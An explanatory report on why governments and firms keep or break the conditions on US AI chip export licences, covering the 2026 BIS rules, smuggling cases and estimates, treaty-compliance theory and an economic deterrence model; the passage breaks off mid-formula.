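# Why states and firms keep or break the conditions on AI chip exports

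## What AI chip export licences require, and who can break them

AI chips are processors that do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running artificial intelligence models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sending such chips to China, and it has since extended the requirement to more countries and buyers. A licence can carry conditions. For example, it may bar the buyer from reselling the chips, or require the buyer to keep them at one site or shut certain users out. The recipients, meaning every government or firm that obtains controlled chips directly or through an intermediary, sometimes keep these conditions and sometimes break them. Economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations have several explanations of why, most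 of which they developed for treaties, crime and inspection in general before AI chips required licences.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Its main reasons for controlling chips are military. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what BIS fears from models that run on them: weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and large-scale disinformation. BIS also wants to preserve an American lead. Even when it eased the terms for China in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it wrote of "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". But the US government also wants the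 world to buy American, as BIS (2026) affirmed in its press statement on the newest rule. A licence serves both aims because it lets a sale go ahead while giving the government a say in where the chips end up.

Whether an export needs a licence generally depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", meaning the applicant should expect a refusal. A licence covers only the transaction the applicant described. If the real buyer or destination is different, the exporter has no permission for the export.

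### One server, from designer to cloud customer

US export law covers three movements: an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" between holders within a foreign country. A Malaysian firm may therefore need US permission to sell a server to another Malaysian firm. The law applies to American goods wherever they are and, through the foreign direct product rule, to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. That rule matters because factories outside the United States make all of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including the H100 and H200, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* by the think tank IAPS. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach for AI chips when it rewrote the controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote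 Access* (2026).

Suppose the shipping papers for a server with eight Nvidia chips list its destination as a data centre in Malaysia. The first duties fall on the foundry, which makes the chips for their designer, and on the company that packages and tests them. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) sets out their obligations. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, whatever the designer calls them. The presumption doesn't apply to designers that BIS has approved or authorised. For other designers' chips, the foundry has to rebut it. In November 2026, BIS removed some of the ways to do this, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

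A server builder then installs the chips and sells the finished machine. The controls cover complete servers as well as loose chips, so they still apply after assembly. If the builder ships the machine abroad, it is the exporter (or the reexporter, if it ships from a plant in Taiwan). It must determine whether the item, country, buyer or use requires a licence, apply for one if so, and describe the deal truthfully.

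Often the builder sells to a distributor, which supplies a reseller. Each takes on the same duties once it sends the server across a border or transfers it to a new holder abroad. A sale between two firms inside the United States is not an export, which leaves a weak point in the chain because the seller may not need a licence and the buyer can export the server the next day. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns its clients that investigators now also look at freight forwarders and banks, which neither buy nor sell the server.

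The data-centre operator takes delivery of the chips, and under the November 2026 rule it still has duties afterwards. An owner or operator that later starts supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

The last party in the chain is the cloud customer, who rents time on the server and never possesses a chip. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that view, a Chinese company could rent time abroad on chips it could not import. In the November rule BIS makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The rule restricts such arrangements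 without reversing the old opinion. It makes those who supply or hold the chips responsible for obtaining a licence, so the customer does not need its own licence merely to log in. But the regulations also forbid anyone to cause or assist another party's violation, and a customer that lies to the operator about its ownership risks breaking that prohibition. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote use itself under export law.

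The host state, the country where the chips are supposed to stay, holds no licence and commits no offence if a local firm breaks one, but BIS can still put pressure on it. In the November rule, BIS commits to watching for countries that tolerate evasion and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export system. BIS may also add foreign firms and people who take part in evasion to the Entity List, its register of parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

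BIS brings civil cases, and the Justice Department brings criminal ones where it has evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. Civil and criminal cases often run at the same time. Individuals can go to prison or lose their export licences, while companies face fines, probation and compulsory audits.

### Knowledge and red flags

Some licence requirements apply regardless of what the exporter believes. A controlled chip going to China needs a licence because of the type of chip and its destination, and an exporter that makes an honest mistake can still face a civil penalty. Other requirements, including the data-centre control of November 2026, depend on what the exporter knows about the eventual user or use.

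The regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. In the definition that BIS quoted in a 2004 notice, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, traces the standard in export law to 1996 and compares it with the American law on foreign bribery, where the same test applies to companies that pay bribes through agents and ask no questions.

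BIS gives sellers practical instructions for applying the standard in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the regulations. A seller may rely on what its customer says about the end use, and repeat it in official filings, unless something looks wrong. If something does, the seller must make enquiries. It may not deliberately stay ignorant, and BIS gives the example of a firm that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. A seller that knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur may not proceed with the deal.

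The case of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, illustrates several red flags. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with exporting AI chips to China through the company, which they had formed 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's account of the complaint, the defendants classified controlled chips as low-technology goods and named freight forwarders as the final users. They also allegedly sold to companies with no record of using such equipment and no infrastructure to run it, and took money from firms that were not receiving any equipment. ALX also failed an end-use check in Singapore, which is a visit or enquiry to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user the exporter declared. BIS's May 2025 guidance adds a check on whether the buyer's site has the power, cooling and floor space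 for the chips ordered.

A supplier that saw several of these signs and shipped anyway would find it hard to deny knowledge. If it saw none of them because the buyer lied convincingly, it would probably be safe from any charge that depends on knowledge. Sellers can therefore be punished for ignoring warning signs, but the standard gives them little reason to investigate a customer whose paperwork looks correct.

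### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS reviews most applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, which is close to a ban. It does the same for Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, listed together in the regulations as "D:5". A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places needs a licence wherever it would receive the chips, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs one too. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), after exporters had asked whether it still applied.

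Since 15 January 2026 there has been an exception for one class of older chip. BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip is going from the United States to a user in China or Macau and falls below two limits. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, passes both tests, and so does AMD's MI325X. To qualify, the exporter must give BIS certifications and supporting evidence on these points:

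- The exports will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from production for American users.
- The quantity sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States, for use there, of the same product.
- No military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or have remote access to them.
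- The recipient has procedures for checking who its customers are, and physical security at the site.
- The exporter has listed every intended remote customer that is in, or has its parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
- A recipient that rents out computing will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to users outside the licence unless BIS agrees, and will not give barred parties remote access to anything trained on the chips.
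- An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States, will test a sample from each shipment there before export.

BIS measures the 50 percent cap in total TPP, counting from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single model, this is the same as counting chips, so a company that had shipped a million H200s to American users could send 500,000 to China. In January 2026, IAPS used another think tank's estimate to put the ceiling at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, and expected it to rise with further US sales.

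The exception covers only direct exports from the United States, so an exporter cannot use it to send an H200 already in Singapore on to Shanghai. The testing requirement brings the foreign-made chips through American customs, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff.

BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by any method it deems appropriate. IAPS considers the requirements sound but doubts that BIS can enforce them. An American customer with a late order might complain, but a foundry has no reason to report how it divides its capacity, and BIS does not see the foundry's order books. IAPS also argues that BIS has almost no leverage over the recipient's promises about security and remote users once the chips are in China, where the Chinese companies themselves have to carry out those promises.

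The second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS issued it. It uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" throughout, as a recent executive order requires. Its main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into such a data centre needs a licence. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, or 95 servers of the kind in the example above. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social media companies choose what to show their users.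 Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would appear to stay below the threshold at each.

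The other main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. Diversion means that chips move to a place, user or use that the export rules or the licence forbid. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). In October 2026 a Malaysian-owned data centre could have received the server in the example without a licence, if it had no Chinese parent and planned no barred use. The same shipment now needs one. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. In one of several reversals in American chip policy, it also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide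 licensing system that BIS never enforced.

### Four kinds of breach

The most obvious breach is sending chips to a destination the rules don't allow. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had allegedly exported, or tried to export, AI chips worth at least $160 million to mainland China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors say straw buyers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or countries such as Thailand. They say workers in American warehouses then replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand, and the shipping papers listed the goods as "adapters".

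Chips can also reach an unauthorised user without leaving the country they were licensed for. The clearest example in Morrison Foerster's survey involves chipmaking equipment, which is subject to the same ban on unlicensed in-country transfers. In January 2026, a European company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred controlled items within China to a foundry on the Entity List.

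Wrong use is harder to detect. The lawful holder keeps the chips at the lawful site but trains a model for a military customer, or rents more computing to Chinese companies than the November rule allows without a licence. Customs officers would have no shipment to stop, and an inspector who counted the machines would find them all in place. IAPS thinks it unlikely that BIS could detect a transfer of model weights on a network inside China, or establish who was logging in.

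A false statement is itself a breach. BIS forbids misrepresentation and the concealment of material facts in licence applications and all other export control documents, so an exporter that inflated its American sales to enlarge its China quota would break the law even if it never shipped a chip. More often, people lie to hide one of the other breaches. Prosecutors allege that the people behind Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no real role in the chip industry, used fake contracts to make chips bound for China appear to be going to users in Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged conspiracy brought in nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.

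A reseller or forwarder is well placed to divert chips to another destination, while misuse is largely up to the data-centre operator and its customers. Anyone who signs a document can falsify it. Some breaches are mistakes by firms that misread a rule or were deceived. The others are deliberate. In the simplest account, a recipient weighs G, its gain from the breach if nobody catches it, against p, the chance that the authorities detect and punish the breach, and everything it would then lose, from the fine to its future supply of chips. The higher p is, and the more the recipient has to lose, the larger G must be to make the breach worthwhile. Even if both face the same fine, a reseller filling one order may be more willing to breach a condition than an operator that hopes to buy American chips for the next ten years, because the operator has more future supply to lose.

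## What counts as compliance, and how much of it there is

A recipient complies with a rule when its conduct matches what the rule requires, whatever its reasons. A university that receives one server on condition that it not be resold, and has no thought of reselling it, complies as fully as a trader who turns down a large offer from a buyer in Shenzhen for fear of prison.

Compliance is different from effectiveness. A rule is effective when it changes conduct in the direction its makers wanted. The no-resale condition has no effect on the university, which would have kept the server anyway. But a rule can affect people who break it. Suppose a reseller would send 1,000 chips to China without controls, but sends only 600 because the controls make the business riskier. The reseller is breaking the law, yet the controls have kept 400 chips out of China. A rule can also fail when everyone complies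 with it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept entirely to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

Depth is the distance between what a rule requires and what people would have done without it. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom devised this definition for treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). To estimate a treaty's depth, they suggest comparing the tariff or pollution level it requires with the level when states signed it, or with the trend before that. The definition also applies to export licences. A ban on resale is shallow for the university and deep for the reseller, who must give up the profit on 1,000 chips. Other things being equal, the deeper a condition is, the larger the gain from breaking it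 (G).

### The rented chips in Malaysia

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia carrying hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fortune (2025) summarised. They planned to use the data to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China. Their company had done this before. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* adds that a subsidiary in Singapore had signed the earlier rental agreement. When Singapore became stricter about exports of AI technology, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register a firm in Malaysia instead, to avoid scrutiny.

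The trip plainly worked against the purpose of the controls, which was to limit the AI that Chinese companies could build with American chips. Whether anyone broke a rule is much less clear. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and BIS did not regard renting out computing as an export. The research group Epoch AI, in a report on smuggling discussed below, describes Chinese customers' use of foreign cloud computing as "generally permitted", subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. It would have been a violation if the work was for a military customer or if whoever bought the servers lied.

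The OECD's incident database entry *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) labels the episode circumvention of the export controls, in a summary written by AI. Malaysia's government said only that it was verifying the reports. Malaysian law may not have covered the rental. *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, 2025) says Malaysia would probably have to expand its Strategic Trade Act, or write new rules, to regulate AI training on rented servers.

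The public facts most naturally suggest that the company complied with the controls and that the controls did little to stop it. They had some effect, since setting up a local firm and carrying the data by hand was more trouble than training the models in China. But for a company willing to go to that trouble, a rule that only kept the chips out of China was fairly shallow. The November 2026 rule is deeper because it also restricts large-scale rental to Chinese companies. What an operator did in 2025 could therefore be a breach in 2027.

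Rented computing may give Chinese users access to more computing power than smuggled chips do. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users could reach about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, compared with 452,000 from smuggled chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit that lets analysts add up different models of chip. According to the article, network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using the remote computing for large-scale training, although the engineers' trip suggests that some of them can work around the distance.

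Newer evidence also doesn't distinguish between the two channels. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, in models from China. These traces are evidence that the developers had access to the chips, but not of where the chips were. A developer could have rented them abroad without breaking any rule then in force.

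### Confusion or calculation

Scholars of treaties have argued since the 1990s about why breaches happen and how common they are. Chayes and Chayes argue that no one can measure the general level of compliance. The legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes know of no evidence offered for this claim. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is just as hard to test.

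They therefore take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply, and give three reasons why this is plausible. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each obligation is worth following, so they usually follow the existing rule. States don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests, and long negotiations give them a chance to shape the terms to suit those interests. Officials also feel bound by law, as most people do.

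On this view, only a few breaches are deliberate defiance. Chayes and Chayes attribute many of the others to unclear wording, states' inability to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their use of the regulated chemicals. Most that failed to report were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help. Rich countries' capacity to comply is limited too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest.

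If this is right, clearer rules and practical assistance will often do more good than punishment. Some deviation may also be tolerable, just as American police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes cheat. The Soviet Union, for example, built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The treaty still survived, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

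Downs and colleagues don't dispute that states comply with most treaties, but they object to the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. In their example, a school board member attends orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in another district that has made no cuts. She counts equally few wrong notes in both places and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, if states sign only treaties that require little of them, compliance will be high with or without enforcement, and it won't show what would happen under a demanding treaty.

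In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Either could gain in the short run by keeping its own tariff higher than agreed, and the other would respond by suspending cooperation for some number of periods. To deter cheating, the cheat must lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained by cheating. The calculation uses a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, so a benefit in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today. A suspension of two periods is then enough to protect a 5 percent cut. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the suspension has to last longer. Beyond a cut of 37.19 percent, even permanent suspension isn't enough.

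The history of arms control fits the argument fairly well. The SALT agreements of the 1970s between the United States and the Soviet Union had little enforcement, and Downs and colleagues show that they also demanded little. The interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Under SALT II, the number of nuclear weapons could still rise by 50 to 70 percent. Even the Montreal Protocol may have demanded little, since most of the reductions came before states ratified it.

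The same article describes breaches that are hard to blame on confusion. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced. Counterexamples include the missile and troop reductions agreed around the end of the Cold War, which were large and came with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to tell how much effect the treaties themselves had.

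Two years later, Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, added a statistical test. He and two colleagues had read 50 multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts and agencies. The researchers scored each agreement on enforcement and on depth, and found that deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship).

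This is good evidence that deep environmental agreements tend to have stronger enforcement provisions, but not that the provisions make states comply, because the researchers didn't correlate either score with compliance. Downs concedes that states might attach penalties to deep agreements because they mistakenly believe penalties work. Testing this would require comparing deep agreements that differ only in enforcement, and few such pairs exist.

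The depth scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since states signed the agreement. Deeper agreements may lead to stronger enforcement, but strong enforcement could also raise the depth score by changing behaviour. A cheap substitute for a polluting chemical could raise the score too, even if the agreement had contributed nothing.

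Neither side of this debate was writing about AI chip licences, which differ from treaties in how their terms are set. States negotiate a treaty together and can weaken its terms, whereas BIS sets the conditions of a licence and recipients can only decide whether to apply on those terms. A firm that intends to keep the conditions has reason to apply, while one that intends to resell in China may prefer to avoid BIS altogether. Licence holders might therefore have an excellent compliance record even if the controls had little influence on anyone else.

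The chip trade offers some support for both explanations. In 2026 exporters were still asking BIS whether a licence requirement from 2023 applied, the kind of uncertainty Chayes and Chayes have in mind. Other breaches are deliberate. Some smugglers have labelled their shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. But prosecutors and journalists look for deliberate schemes, so honest mistakes rarely become public, and a list of known cases will make breaches look more calculated than they are overall.

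### Estimates of the chips smuggled to China

The published figures estimate how many chips reached China in violation of the controls. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and divert some of the chips.

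The researchers didn't know how many front companies existed or how much each one bought, so they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although they warn that the listings are probably unreliable.

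ChinaTalk extended this work to 2025 with a new simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents for that year. It added the figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, treating them as equal to H100s, to reach the 452,000 mentioned above. The result is sensitive to single cases. The same simulation had given 240,000 for 2025 before prosecutors announced their case against people at the server maker Super Micro.

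Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch modelled these two stages separately and compared the results.

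The diversion model starts with alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly nine-tenths of that comes from the Super Micro case and from chips that journalists could not account for at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second adjustment matters more. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power, with a median of 25 percent.

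That assumption strongly affects the estimate. For example, 200,000 detected chips would imply a total of 250,000 diverted chips if 80 percent are detected, but 2 million if 10 percent are. Nobody has measured the share for AI chips, and Epoch based its median estimate of that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The model's result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

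The resale model starts from the Chinese market, where selling controlled chips is legal and traders can advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages the simulated results of the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging narrows the interval, so the final range looks more precise than either model's, even though some of the same reports support both models.

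| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For 2025, Epoch's median estimate is 280,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's is 216,000. The gap is wider in computing power, at 480,000 and 312,000 H100-equivalents, because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of the new Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure, and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS. An error in the CNAS work could therefore affect all three estimates, which makes their broad agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

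Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on guesses about vendors or detection. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026), Juniewicz, who also wrote Epoch's April report, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect such a gap if smugglers lied to customs officers in Malaysia and told the truth in China, where they had less to fear.

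Such gaps can have innocent causes too. Import values often include freight and insurance. Customs authorities usually record where imported goods were made, so China may record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips. If the whole $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers, it would represent very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro case, which would fit within Epoch's estimate for all routes together.

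C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. It found in Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often hard to spot because they were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 diverted shipments in Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million and passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China.

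These sums are tiny compared with the gap in the Malaysian data, but C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, and considers its figures almost certainly too low. The figures are better evidence that particular chips arrived than of how many arrived. All the estimates cover only China, but in November 2026, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that offered restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in Russia, including one that claimed to get them from Malaysia.

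### Why there is no compliance rate

A compliance rate would be the number of recipients that kept their conditions, divided by the number that had conditions to keep. The smuggling estimates supply neither number. Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 97 percent can't all be counted as compliant, because much of it belongs to American companies that use it at home and never needed an export licence, so they had no conditions to keep.

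Counting chips and counting recipients can also give very different answers. Suppose 100 firms receive chips on the condition that they don't resell them. Ninety-nine firms have 1,000 chips each and keep them, and one has 100,000 chips and resells them all to China. Ninety-nine percent of the firms have complied, but about half of the chips are in China. The share of chips diverted matters more to someone worried about China's computing power, while the share of firms that complied is more useful for explaining how recipients behave.

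Most of the known cases also don't involve a licence. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shippers had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The allegations in Operation Gatekeeper are similar. People who smuggle chips this way break the requirement to have a licence rather than the terms of one. Their conduct is evidence of how people evade the system, but only indirect evidence of how licensed recipients behave.

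Until recently, the places where diversion seems most common also had few licence terms to study. Before November 2026, an ordinary Malaysian-owned data centre could import Nvidia servers without a licence. In China, the conditions on H200 sales date only from January 2026, and ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because their regulatory status was still unresolved.

CNAS has proposed that BIS require sellers to notify it of every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That would show how many recipients there are and what each should be holding. BIS would still have to check a random sample of recipients to find out how many had kept their conditions, because a sample of suspicious cases would exaggerate how common breaches are.

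## Penalties weighed against the profit from diversion

In most of the known chip-smuggling cases, the accused allegedly lied about what they were shipping and who would receive it. People who do that usually know the rule and expect to profit from breaking it. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people commit a crime when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money lawfully, so offenders need not have unusual motives.

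For a trader with a single shipment to sell, the argument has five premises:

1. The trader compares what a breach and lawful trade would bring on average, and chooses the better one.
2. A breach that nobody catches earns the trader G more than lawful trade would.
3. With probability p, the authorities detect the breach and punish it. The trader then loses the gain and pays a penalty F, which includes whatever sum the trader would give to avoid prison.
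4. The person who decides on the breach is also the one who collects G and pays F.
5. The trader has a roughly accurate idea of p and F.

So a government can reduce crime by raising either p or F. Becker pointed out that catching more offenders takes investigators and courts, while a larger fine costs the government little. He also concluded that a government shouldn't try to prevent every offence, because at some point prevention costs more than the harm it avoids. The policy analyst Lennart Heim makes a similar point about chip smuggling in an article by The Wire China, saying that the ideal amount is zero but aiming for zero isn't cost-effective.

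### The condition for a one-time trader

Count the result of lawful trade as zero. A breach then brings (1 − p)G − pF on average, and the trader complies when that is zero or less:

(1 − p)G ≤ pF

Adding pG to both sides gives G ≤ p(G + F), so the trader complies when

p ≥ G / (G + F)

Suppose a reseller holds servers that cost $10 million and could sell them in China for 1.5 times that. The profit, G, is $5 million. If the fine, F, is twice the value of the servers, or $20 million, the threshold is 5/25, and the reseller complies if the chance of punishment is at least 20 percent. If the servers sell for twice their cost, G is $10 million and the threshold rises to 10/30, or 33 percent. These prices are illustrative. The last column of the table shows how the threshold changes if the government can collect only $1 million of the fine.

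| Resale price | Gain (G) | Threshold with a $20 million fine | Threshold if only $1 million is collectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times cost | $5 million | 20% | 83% |
| 2 times cost | $10 million | 33% | 91% |
| 3 times cost | $20 million | 50% | 95% |

The fine of twice the value comes from the U.S. Export Control Reform Act, which caps a civil penalty at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties are separate. Conspiring to violate the Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Smuggling charges add five or ten years, depending on the offence. A company convicted of smuggling can face a fine of twice its gross gain. If the court counted only the profit as gain, F would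 be 2G and the threshold would be one-third at any resale price.

Penalties are rising, and bills before Congress could raise them further, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the think tank CSIS.

### How tighter controls raise the reward

The resale price depends partly on the controls themselves. When the United States makes chips harder to obtain in China, buyers there bid more for the ones that arrive, and G rises. In the example, if the resale price rises from 1.5 to 2 times cost, p must rise by 13 percentage points to deter the reseller from diverting chips.

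Lawrence Martin and Arvind Panagariya brought Becker's reasoning into the economics of trade in *Smuggling, Trade, and Price Disparity* (1984). In their model, smugglers also trade legally, and the chance of being caught rises with the share of their business that is illegal. Wang's *Coalition Formation in Coercive Trade* (2025) adapted the model to countries that import restricted goods and pass them on. Wang's model covers trade controls in general, and applying it to AI chips is an extension.

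Wang begins with two groups of countries that sell the same product to a target country. One group enforces export controls, which raise its cost of selling there, and the other evades them. In the model, each extra dollar of cost raises the price in the target country by a third of a dollar. The enforcing group sells two-thirds of a unit less, and the evading group sells a third of a unit more. The controls therefore reduce the target's total supply, but they also make evasion more profitable.

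The second step looks at one small country in the evading group. In this report's notation, its expected profit from re-exports is

(1 − p)(P − P\*/β)M

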